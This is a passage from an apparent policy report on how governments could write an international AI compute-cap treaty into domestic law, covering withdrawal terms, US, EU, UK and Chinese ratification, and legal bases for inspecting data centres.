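Finke would let a country leave the agreement because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. His example is a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, members might still be bound by the cap when their new rival began training. Four months is fairly short but not unusual. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 28% of the notice periods were no longer than that. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice and the Paris Agreement requires a year, while the Washington Naval Treaty required two years.

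The argument assumes that the threat comes from outside the treaty. If the member giving notice were the United States or China, which already have vast data centres, it could begin a forbidden run on the day it left without building anything, and the others would have only four months to respond. Finke accepts that his calculation changes if members can detect or prevent a build-up of chips elsewhere. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would not include a right to withdraw.

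The treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, the country must send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad under the agency's control, or destroy them. After it withdraws, other countries could still take "protective actions" against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, countries would first have to try other means, such as sanctions.

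These terms would protect the remaining members better, but few governments would accept them. A great power would have to promise to surrender a whole industry if it withdrew. A compromise might let a country leave on short notice if it could show that an outsider was catching up, and require long notice otherwise. Inspectors could keep monitoring the departing country's chips until the notice period ended.

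### What the licence should do when the treaty changes

Ruritania's law should let the AI office lower the limit quickly. Under both strict drafts, the head of the treaty's technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lasts 30 days unless the governing council extends it.

Suppose the cap falls from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 operations on 1 March, when a Ruritanian company with a valid permit is halfway through a run of 8 × 10^23 and so already past the new limit. Its permit should require it to save the model and stop, and let it resume on 31 March if the council has not approved the change. If Ruritania had copied the FRONTIER Act's procedure, under which a new threshold takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, the emergency limit would have expired five months before the domestic rule could begin. The permit should also warn the company from the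 start that its run may be interrupted, which would make it harder for a foreign investor to claim that Ruritania had promised otherwise.

Raising the limit is less urgent. If the treaty body raises its limit, Ruritania may keep its lower one, because the treaty sets only the minimum level of control. But Ruritania could no longer cite the treaty to justify its stricter limit to a trade panel. The AI office should therefore have a deadline, perhaps three months, to raise the limit or publish its evidence for keeping it.

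Ruritania should review chip exports to another country as soon as that country gives notice that it is leaving the treaty. Suppose Freedonia gives four months' notice while its companies have 5,000 chips on order from Ruritania. Under the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treaty, the presumption is that chip sales between members are allowed and sales to non-members are refused. If Ruritania could hold the shipment during the notice period, it could keep Freedonia from stocking up before it left. Ruritania might still have to defend the delay under trade law, so its licensing office should decide each case individually and give reasons. Ruritania's own developers should remain under the cap, since one country's departure does not release the others.

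The licence requirement should also stay in force if Ruritania itself leaves the treaty or the treaty ends. Otherwise, a company could immediately start a training run of any size without having to tell the AI office. The law could set a fallback threshold, such as the 10^26 operations Ruritania uses now, and apply it to training as well as release until parliament chose another.

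## How would a government turn an AI treaty into domestic law?

An AI treaty would bind governments, and each government would then have to make the treaty's limits binding on companies. In the United States this would take an act of Congress, even if two thirds of the Senate had already approved the treaty. Britain would also need a statute. The European Union could probably conclude a treaty on commercial models by itself, but its 27 member states would have to take part if the treaty imposed duties on armed forces. China could ratify quickly, but its main difficulty would be getting regulators and local officials to enforce the limits.

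### Three ways for the United States to join

In American law, "treaty" has a narrower meaning than in the Vienna Convention and covers only agreements that the president ratifies with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Mulligan (2023) calls other binding agreements "executive agreements" in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress, and cites estimates that they make up more than 90% of all the country's binding international agreements. Congress approves some of these through ordinary legislation, as it did the USMCA. The president makes others under an earlier treaty or the powers of the office.

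Democrats will hold 56 of the Senate's 100 seats from January 2027. The table assumes that every senator votes and every Democrat agrees.

| Route | Senate votes needed | Republican senators needed | House of Representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | 11 | No vote on the treaty itself |
| Agreement approved by ordinary legislation | 51 to pass, but normally 60 to end debate | 4 | Simple majority |
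| President's own executive agreement | None | None | No vote |

The Senate's 60-vote threshold can stop even routine bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for 65 years, but this year the Senate failed to end debate on whether to take it up, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

The treaty route is harder than it looks in the table because supporters would have to win two rounds of votes. They would need 67 Senate votes for the treaty, then 60 Senate votes and a House majority for the law that carries it out. On the ordinary route, one bill can approve the agreement and create the licensing regime. On either route, the president has to support the agreement, since only the president can negotiate and ratify it.

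No court has decided which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. When opponents of NAFTA argued that the agreement should have gone to the Senate, an appeals court declined to rule because it considered the question political. By custom, though, most arms control agreements are treaties, and the Senate has declared that it will consider agreements limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. A 1961 statute, however, allows approval by either treaty or legislation, and Congress used legislation in 1972 to approve an interim nuclear arms agreement with the Soviet Union.

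Both strict drafts of an AI treaty would cap military training runs as well as commercial ones, so senators could plausibly demand a two-thirds vote. An agreement that covered only commercial developers would look more like a trade deal. Its supporters would have a better case for avoiding the two-thirds vote, but it would not limit military models.

A president acting alone could do much less. The Supreme Court has upheld agreements made by the president alone mainly when they settled financial claims with foreign governments. A president could probably agree to share the results of government safety tests with Britain, but could not use an agreement to make it a crime to train an AI model without a license.

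### Why penalties need a statute

In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans by not telling them after their arrest that they could contact their consulate, and that American courts had to review their convictions. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, whom it had sentenced to death for murder.

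In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the United States' promise in the United Nations Charter that it "undertakes to comply" with decisions of the International Court of Justice. The majority sided with Texas, reading this as a promise of future action by the government, which judges could not enforce until Congress passed a law. The president could not make it enforceable either, because turning this kind of treaty into domestic law is the job of Congress. Texas executed Medellín that August, although the United States was still bound by its international obligation.

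The main duties in the AI drafts fall on governments. Until Congress acted, an American company could ignore a clause under which "each party shall prohibit" training above 10^24 operations. Drafters could try to address companies directly, but lower courts have said that a treaty cannot create crimes or spend public money by itself, and a licensing office needs both penalties and a budget. The Senate can also make its consent conditional on a declaration that the treaty is not self-executing.

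Congress should therefore pass the law before the president ratifies. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, a year and a half later. Scher and colleagues' draft would give each country only 120 days to find and register its large chip clusters.

### Does a treaty give Congress more power?

In the United States, a treaty can let Congress regulate some matters that the Constitution otherwise leaves to the states. In 1914 and 1915, two federal courts struck down federal protection for migratory birds, reasoning that wildlife belonged to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. In Missouri v. Holland (1920), the Supreme Court upheld that law, holding that Congress may implement a valid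 treaty even on subjects otherwise reserved to the states.

The court was more cautious in Bond v. United States (2014). A woman had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on the thumb. Federal prosecutors charged her under the Chemical Weapons Convention's implementing act. The court left Missouri v. Holland in place but read the act as not covering her, assuming that Congress had not meant it to reach ordinary local crime.

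Congress would rarely need a treaty to regulate frontier training. Its power over interstate commerce already covers companies that buy chips from other states and sell models nationwide. In 2005 the Supreme Court let Congress ban cannabis that people grew at home for their own use. Bond v. United States matters more for small cases. Scher and colleagues propose requiring 14 days' notice before anyone moves an AI chip. Under Bond, a judge might doubt that Congress meant to make it a federal crime for a student to carry four chips to another laboratory on the same campus without giving notice. The implementing act should state whether it covers such moves.

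A treaty cannot override constitutional rights. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules restricted speech, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Model weights may get less protection, since they instruct a computer and no human can read them. The treaty drafts' restrictions on AI research would face a much stronger challenge, because a research paper is plainly speech. Inspections under a treaty would also have to respect constitutional limits on searches.

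### What would happen to state AI laws?

A self-executing treaty overrides state laws that conflict with it. A treaty that needs implementing legislation leaves those laws in place until Congress acts, so joining such a treaty would not by itself displace California's law on frontier models (SB 53) or the similar laws in New York and Illinois.

Agreements the president makes alone can occasionally override state law. In 2003 the Supreme Court set aside a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with presidential agreements with European governments. But the Medellín ruling limited this power to a narrow group of cases, mostly about settling claims, where Congress had long accepted the practice. If President Trump signed an AI agreement with China on his own, California could almost certainly keep enforcing SB 53.

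Congress would have to decide whether the treaty's limits are a minimum standard or the only rule. Suppose the treaty caps training at 10^24 operations and California sets a cap of 10^23. A California company can obey both by staying under the lower figure, so the state's cap need not conflict with the treaty. If Congress wanted a single national limit, it would have to expressly override California's. Representative Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act, which would override only weaker state laws, would be a good model for a treaty that sets a minimum standard.

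### What could existing statutes do?

The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the US government could not run a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models under existing law, but that some existing powers could support parts of one.

The most useful US law is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. One section allows the government to demand information from companies. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on the training of large models, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could use the section again for a treaty's reporting duties and perhaps for its chip register. Past governments used it mostly for one-off surveys, so a company might challenge a permanent reporting system.

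Another section protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements made with the president's approval. The institute suggests that AI developers could use it to agree on a pause or on how fast to enlarge their training runs. The idea is realistic, since Trump invoked the same power in June 2026 to let munitions makers cooperate, as Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reported. Such an agreement would not bind a developer that declined to join.

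To compel developers, the government would have to use the president's power to allocate scarce materials. In theory, it could reserve advanced chips for developers that met its safety conditions, much like a licence. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the Covid-19 pandemic the government used related powers to increase production, not restrain it. The penalties are also tiny for this industry. Someone who wilfully disobeys an allocation order risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, whereas the FRONTIER Act would impose a penalty of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

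Most of the Defense Production Act also keeps expiring. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The next deadline was 30 September 2026, and a House bill would extend it by five years, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains. The bill would limit the president's control over the general civilian distribution of a material to one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. Congress has so far passed only a short-term extension of defence production powers, in a stopgap law that Trump signed in September, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The power to approve voluntary agreements is safer because it does not expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes.

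Other statutes would fill some gaps:

- *Export controls* can restrict sending chips and unpublished model weights abroad. They generally do not apply to software that a developer has published for everyone.
- *Emergency economic powers* let the president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency that comes largely from abroad. The Commerce Department relied on them in January 2024 when it proposed that cloud companies identify foreign customers and report large training runs. The statute exempts "informational materials", which might include model weights.
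- *Government contracts* can require suppliers to submit models for testing before release. A developer could avoid the condition by giving up federal business.

These powers are strongest on information and weakest on stopping a domestic company from training a larger model. The FRONTIER Act, if passed as introduced, would weaken them further by preventing officials from using older statutes to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

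A president could use existing law to join a modest agreement without Congress. Mulligan describes a theory that the president may make a binding agreement if existing law already allows the government to carry it out and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration made similar arguments when it joined a convention on mercury pollution. Critics answer that the power to carry out an agreement doesn't include the power to make one. Under this theory, a president could commit the country to report training runs and register chips. Other governments would have reason to worry about how long the commitment would last, since the next president could withdraw alone and part of the legal basis might expire sooner.

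### When an international body changes the limit

Both strict drafts would let an international body lower the compute cap without countries ratifying the change. But an American court has refused to enforce a comparable decision under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer.

The protocol bans rich countries from producing methyl bromide, a pesticide, after 2004, except for uses that its parties agree are critical. In March 2004 the parties approved 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in the United States in 2005. They allowed 7,659 tonnes of new production and expected the rest to come from existing stocks. They had also agreed that countries should authorise new production only where stocks were insufficient. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted the full 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks were apparently large enough to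 cover all 8,942. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Council and held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol were political commitments between governments, which federal courts could not enforce. If those decisions were binding law, the court reasoned, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. The court imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and said that if diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think American drivers had to obey it.

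Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) observed that this warning about delegation caught lawyers' attention immediately. The court's holding was narrower than the warning. One judge stressed in a separate opinion that the protocol contained only an "agreement to agree" on exemptions, and that the court had not decided whether an international tribunal's judgment would bind American courts.

Suppose an AI treaty's technical body cuts the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 operations while an American company is halfway through a run of 8 × 10^23. If the implementing act mentions only the original cap, the company may legally finish the run, which would put the United States in breach of the treaty. One of the court's objections was that the Montreal Protocol did not suggest that the parties' decisions would bind domestic courts. Clearer language in an AI treaty would help with that objection, but it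 would not remove the constitutional doubt and might force a court to rule on it.

American ozone law handles changes to the protocol in two ways. Congress defined the protocol to include "adjustments" that the parties adopt later, which are separate from the decisions in the lawsuit. A similar definition in an AI act would update the cap automatically. For methyl bromide, however, Congress told the EPA to follow the timetable as it stood on 21 October 1998, and to be no stricter. A fixed timetable protects companies from surprises, but it would be a bad choice for a compute cap, which has to fall as training methods improve.

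Automatic updating is riskier for AI than for ozone because a new compute cap could stop a multibillion-dollar project overnight. The D.C. Circuit mentioned the definition but didn't rule on whether it was constitutional. Automatic updating would be easier to defend under Scher and colleagues' agreement, which gives the United States a veto on the council, than under the companion treaty, where a majority of 15 countries could outvote the United States.

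The safest solution is to have an American official make each change. Congress could authorise the Under Secretary of Commerce to set the cap anywhere between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and require a new order within two days of a decision by the treaty body. A company that exceeded the cap would be breaking an American rule, made within limits set by Congress, and could challenge it in an American court. The order would have to take effect before the usual public consultation, since an emergency cap may last only 30 days. A president who disagreed could still tell the Under Secretary not to act, which would put the country in breach of the treaty but make clear who was responsible.

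No drafting can stop Congress from later passing a statute that conflicts with a treaty. American courts would apply the later statute, but the United States would still be in breach of the treaty under international law. Courts therefore try to read the two as consistent, according to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law.

### The European Union

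The EU can conclude an international agreement without its member states if the agreement may affect common EU rules or alter their scope. This principle goes back to a 1971 court case about lorry drivers' working hours. Once member states have adopted common rules, none may make a separate deal that undermines those rules. The AI Act is a set of common rules, and the EU joined the Council of Europe's AI convention as a single party. For most agreements of this kind, the European Parliament must consent and the Council, where national ministers sit, decides by qualified majority, so one government cannot block the deal.

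A cap on training is less clearly within the AI Act's scope, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Providers may have to notify the Commission during training, but the Act does not limit the size of a training run. Germany, for example, could argue that banning a model that nobody intends to sell does not affect the Act.

Even if Germany were right, the EU might not need 27 national ratifications. The EU and its members share power over the internal market, and the Council may let the EU act alone on a shared subject. The EU would have to show that the cap really concerned the market, for example by showing that different national caps would drive developers from one country to another. In 2000 the EU's top court annulled a ban on tobacco advertising partly because it did too little to remove obstacles to trade. A cap that the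 EU justified only as protection against extinction could meet the same objection.

If a treaty imposed military duties, the member states would almost certainly have to join it alongside the EU. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Both the EU and its members would therefore have to join a treaty based on either strict draft. Joint ratification can be slow. The EU and Canada signed a trade agreement in 2016, and ten member states had not ratified it by 2024, though most of it applied provisionally.

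Negotiators could avoid some of the delay by putting the military duties in a separate protocol. Commercial developers would then come under the cap while national parliaments debated the protocol. But China or the United States might refuse to accept the commercial cap before knowing whether France's army would be bound.

The EU would also need a faster way to adopt the treaty body's decisions. The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, but the change takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. A 30-day emergency cap would expire before the EU's change took effect. The Act's fines are administrative, so any prison sentences would have to come from national criminal law.

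### The United Kingdom

British ministers can ratify a treaty without a vote in its favour. They must normally put the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can vote repeatedly to delay ratification. Once ratified, the treaty binds the country under international law but does not change domestic law. Britain's highest court confirmed this in 1989, when creditors of the bankrupt International Tin Council tried to make its member governments pay. The judges refused to enforce rights that existed only in a treaty.

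Governments usually pass the law before ratifying the treaty. Britain's Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and Britain ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention the following month. A government with a solid Commons majority could do the same for a compute cap, and would not need a supermajority in either house.

Later changes are also easier in Britain than in the United States. British shipping law lets ministers write regulations that refer to an international convention as amended from time to time, so domestic rules change along with the treaty. Parliament could authorise the same approach for AI. No written constitution stops it from delegating such a decision, though it might want a right to cancel a new cap it disliked.

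### China

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members that usually meets every two months, decides whether China ratifies important treaties. These include treaties that conflict with existing Chinese law, as a treaty capping compute probably would. The Communist Party leadership controls the outcome, so a treaty it supported would pass.

China's constitution does not settle whether treaties rank above ordinary laws, and the government generally issues domestic rules to carry out treaties. It adopted regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, over a year before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. To carry out an AI treaty, it could similarly extend its present AI filing system, which covers only services offered to the public, into a permit system for training AI models.

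Some treaty proposals assume a kind of regulator that China does not have. A Narrow Path, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators that are independent of political decisions and strong enough to stop training runs or dissolve companies. China's internet regulator is also an office of the Communist Party. Critics argue that a regulator that is part of the party would give in when leaders wanted a model finished, perhaps by under-reporting one training run and then accepting a weak test on another.

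In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. They had approved the sale only weeks earlier, but reversed course after the company's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. The case suggests that regulators can stop almost any company when the leadership agrees, but it doesn't show that they can apply a fixed limit to a company the leadership favours.

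Civil nuclear power offers a more workable standard. The IAEA's nuclear safety convention, which China has joined, requires the nuclear regulator to be separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, but allows it to be part of the government. China's nuclear safety regulator sits in the environment ministry, while a different ministry oversees the agency that promotes the industry. An AI treaty could require the same separation. It could also require regulators to have enough expert staff to test models, and to keep records that other countries can check.

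The United States might have difficulty meeting even this standard. The FRONTIER Act would put its regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, and the president could dismiss the official in charge. A treaty that required regulators to be fully independent of politics might therefore exclude the two countries whose participation matters most.

In China, local governments could also weaken enforcement. Provincial officials gain from investment and growth, so they may protect a successful AI company or a large data centre from inspectors sent by Beijing. Officials in Hebei and Shandong did something similar during the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, when they under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Enforcement improved after the central government sent its own inspection teams. China's implementing rules should therefore require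 data centres to report directly to the national regulator and bar provincial governments from granting exemptions.

The rules would also have to cover developers that split up training. A developer could train parts of a model in different provinces, keep each part just below the computing cap, and combine them afterwards. The regulator would detect this only if the law counted all the computing used for the finished model and one office received the reports from every province.

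## Could international inspectors enter AI companies and data centres?

International inspectors already visit private chemical plants and civil nuclear facilities in the United States under treaties that the country has joined. Congress could pass a law allowing similar inspections of AI companies and data centres. An owner could insist on a warrant, but a judge would normally grant one for a routine visit. Trade secrets and state secrets are bigger obstacles, and under the chemical weapons law the president can turn inspectors away.

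### What would inspectors look at?

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors under a treaty that caps training would have to check that developers' declarations are true and that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips without declaring it. They would need four kinds of evidence to check the declarations.

| Evidence | What the law must let inspectors do | Ready now? |
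|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Enter, count chips, read serial numbers, install cameras and seals | Yes |
| Power and workloads | Read electricity meters and attach measuring devices | Only for rough estimates |
| Training records | Read logs and code, and rerun samples of the work | Reading yes; rerunning needs computers that both sides trust |
| Evaluation results | Watch or repeat tests, and confirm that the developer tested the right model | Partly, with inspectors on site |

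Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately. Most of the other methods they review need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of staff.

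Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. An electricity meter shows that a data centre is busy, but the work could be AI training or a climate simulation. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software on uncooperative operators.

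Inspectors could instead check whether a data centre's declared work accounts for all its available computing time. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If its declared work adds up to 6.9 million, inspectors need an explanation for the other 300,000. That is only about 4% of the total, but at full speed it is enough for roughly 10^24 operations, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow for a whole training run. The accounting would therefore have to be very accurate.

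Meters built into the chips would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into wide enough use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, still only a schematic design, that would record a cluster's network traffic so that inspectors could check it later for undeclared work. A licensing law could let inspectors enter, count and seal straight away, and require developers to accept approved measuring devices once they exist.

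Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that the second job, finding undeclared chips, is the weak point of the whole system. They report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch, which looked only for large sites, has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips. Inspectors would therefore need a right to visit undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only the technology, and warn that legal and commercial barriers may stop inspectors sooner than technical ones.

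### How the United States admits chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent, because inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit ordinary commercial factories that have trade secrets to protect.

Under the U.S. Code, American officials must first ask whoever is in charge of the site for consent, which may be refused "for any reason or no reason". If it is refused, the government needs a warrant, and the kind depends on the type of visit.

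For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows that the plant must report its chemicals and that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures. The government doesn't have to suspect a violation. A similar AI law could let inspectors visit any registered data centre chosen by an AI treaty's procedures.

A country that suspects another of a violation can request a *challenge* inspection of any site, declared or not. If the site's owner refuses, the US government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires evidence that a violation has probably happened. Suppose China suspects that a forbidden training run is hidden in a Nevada warehouse. It would have to hand over its evidence, which might come from a spy, and an American judge might still find it too weak. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for this problem by requiring the host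 to give as much access as it can, taking account of its constitutional rules on searches. Without such a clause in an AI treaty, a judge's refusal to issue a warrant could put the United States in breach.

Congress added several protections:

- The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.
- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
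- Inspectors may not see research, pricing, personnel or patent data unless the treaty requires it.
- A company can claim compensation from the US government if an inspector takes or reveals its secrets without permission. Once it has made a basic case, the government has to disprove it, under the U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998).

Frontier developers would probably demand the last of these, but it could be extremely expensive. The secrets of a chemical process may be worth millions of dollars, whereas a leading model can cost billions to develop.

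### Did these terms weaken the treaty?

The president's power to refuse inspections drew the most criticism. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that it directly contradicts the American promise to accept challenge inspections at any time and place. Under the treaty, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the inspected country has no veto. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the power and the limit on samples were meant to protect national security and commercial secrets, and that the treaty's supporters feared other countries would copy the terms.

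In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a review of the treaty's first four years, Tucker reported that India and Russia had taken steps to adopt exemptions similar to the American ones. He argued that the US president's power to refuse a challenge inspection does damage even if no president uses it, since Washington could hardly object if Iran claimed the same right. No country had requested a challenge inspection by then, so the harm he described came from the American example and not from an actual refusal.

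Tucker also found problems with routine visits. American officials drew plant boundaries so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm that banned chemicals were absent. The United States declared its chemical industry sites three years late, so European companies took most of the early inspections, and in 1999 European governments refused to accept more inspections until Washington complied. This is another reason for Congress to pass an AI law before the president ratifies the treaty.

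A presidential veto over inspections would do more harm to an AI treaty than it has done to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Few chemical plants do secret government work, but the leading AI developers and cloud companies sell to armies and intelligence agencies, so a president could cite security to keep inspectors out of almost any large data centre. The limit on samples suits AI better than chemistry, because a laboratory in The Hague could do much more harm with a copy of a model's weights than with a vial of solvent. Inspectors should therefore leave with only their results.

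### How the nuclear rules protect secrets

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information and wider access than ordinary nuclear safeguards do. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States did not have to accept it. It joined partly to show other countries that inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

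The US version protects secrets in two ways. Under *managed access*, the host limits what inspectors see while letting them answer their question. In a data centre, the operator might turn off screens that display training code while an inspector counts chips. Under the *national security exclusion*, the United States declares nothing about places that the U.S. Code describes as "of direct national security significance" and allows no inspections there.

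Managed access would work well for AI, but the exclusion would not if the treaty also capped military training. The United States openly has nuclear weapons, so closing a weapons laboratory to the IAEA hides no violation. The strict AI drafts, however, would hold the American army to the same cap as everyone else, and a closed military data centre is where China would expect to find a forbidden training run. A treaty limited to commercial developers could keep the exclusion, as long as those developers could not move a forbidden run to a military site.

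The rules on entry resemble those for chemical inspections. Officials first seek the owner's consent, then an administrative warrant if the owner refuses. But the Additional Protocol sometimes requires access at two hours' notice or less. In those cases, U.S. law lets officials enter without consent or a warrant, to the extent that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, allows it. Congress thus left the courts to decide when such entry is constitutional. Anyone who wilfully obstructs a visit can be fined up to $25,000 a day, a small sum for a frontier developer.

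Some of the smaller safeguards would be worth copying. The U.S. Code requires government staff to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times, and requires the president to have the security of inspected sites assessed at least every five years. It does not allow inspectors from countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. At private sites, it also keeps environmental and workplace-safety officials out of the visiting party, so a company has less reason to fear that a treaty inspection will turn into an investigation of something else. The equivalent in an AI law would be to keep out competition and copyright officials.

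### Does a licence make inspection easier?

Supporters of licensing can point to the rules for nuclear operators. *IAEA inspections*, a federal rule in the eCFR, requires licensees to allow any IAEA visit that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved. They must also let the IAEA examine records, install its own measuring equipment and apply seals. If an inspector asks, they must ship nuclear samples to the address the inspector gives, whereas the chemical weapons law forbids sending samples abroad. An NRC employee joins every visit. Ruritania could put nearly the same duties into its AI permit, with meters on the power supply and seals on the server racks.

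American courts have ruled both ways on whether the government can inspect a business without a warrant. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor had turned away a workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court ruled for the contractor, but said that inspectors could get a warrant by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan, even if they had no reason to suspect it of a violation.

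In New York v. Burger (1987), by contrast, the court upheld a warrantless search in which police found stolen vehicles at a Brooklyn junkyard. It reasoned that vehicle dismantling was a "closely regulated" industry, in which owners can expect little privacy. The court allowed such searches only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, surprise inspections are necessary, and the law limits the time, place and scope of a search well enough to replace a warrant.

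An AI licensing law could plausibly meet all three. Preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest, and a developer could change computer records much faster than a junkyard could move its cars. Congress could limit visits to licensed data centres and to the evidence the treaty requires. The court also said in a 1972 case about a gun dealer that someone who accepts a federal licence knows inspections come with it.

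City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) makes the argument riskier. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. The court struck this down because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. The hotels needed licences too, but the majority held that this and other ordinary rules did not make them closely regulated. It said the court had put only four industries in that category: alcohol sales, firearms, mining and junkyards.

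AI developers differ from hotels, though, because danger to the public would be the whole reason for licensing frontier models, while the majority noted that running a hotel poses no inherent serious danger. Frontier AI has no long history of regulation, but in a 1981 case about mine inspections the court said this could not be decisive, because otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. A court might well accept the argument for a data centre that trains frontier models, but would be much less likely to accept it for a university with a few dozen chips, which Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s would also cover.

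Making consent to inspections a condition of a licence could be challenged in court, because courts are wary when a government makes people give up a constitutional right to get a permit they need. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act forbids officials to require such a waiver as a condition of a contract or "any benefit from the United States". If an AI law copied that provision, a developer could argue that its licence was a benefit and its consent was void.

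Consent also covers only the party that gives it. A cloud company could let inspectors count the chips in its building. If a developer rents those chips, the inspectors would probably need the developer's consent, or another warrant, to read its training records.

Even if a court required warrants, a licence would make them easier to get. The register would show which sites exist, the licence would specify what records they must keep, and the inspection plan would supply the neutral criteria that Barlow's requires. The regulator could also suspend the licence of a company that kept refusing inspections. A licence would help much less with undeclared sites, because the government would still need evidence of a violation to search the Nevada warehouse.

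### When the test results are classified

The US government classifies some of its current testing of frontier models because the tests cover subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. This is a problem for the last kind of evidence in the table, because a licence that requires a company to cooperate with foreign inspectors does not make it lawful to show them classified results. The inspectors might learn only that a model had passed, and have to trust the government's account of the test.

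Nuclear law partly solves this problem. Another NRC rule requires licensees to let IAEA representatives see classified information relevant to a visit, but only if the commission has authorised those representatives in writing. The US government controls each disclosure, so the rule would help only when Washington wanted to cooperate. For an AI treaty, it would be simpler to agree on a separate set of unclassified tests that inspectors could watch. These tests would have to leave out the most dangerous questions, so they would be weaker evidence of safety. A cap on computing power avoids most of the difficulty, because inspectors can check it without knowing what the model can do.

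### National inspectors and international auditors

A treaty could leave most inspections to national authorities and have an international body check their work. Civil aviation works roughly like this. National authorities license and inspect airlines, and since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, has audited those authorities. For AI, this arrangement would expose far fewer trade secrets to foreign officials, and a domestic regulator would handle any warrants.

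The weakness of relying on domestic enforcement is that a government might cheat together with its own companies. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China could each check that the other's enforcement is genuine. An auditor that only read reports would not detect such cheating, so it would need to repeat some of the inspections itself.

Suppose Ruritania's AI office inspects all 40 of the country's large data centres every year, and an international body picks eight at random to inspect again. If the office has falsified its reports on five of the 40, the international body has about a 69% chance of picking at least one of those five in the first year, and about a 91% chance over two years. The check works only if a second visit would expose a false report and Ruritania can't influence which sites are picked.

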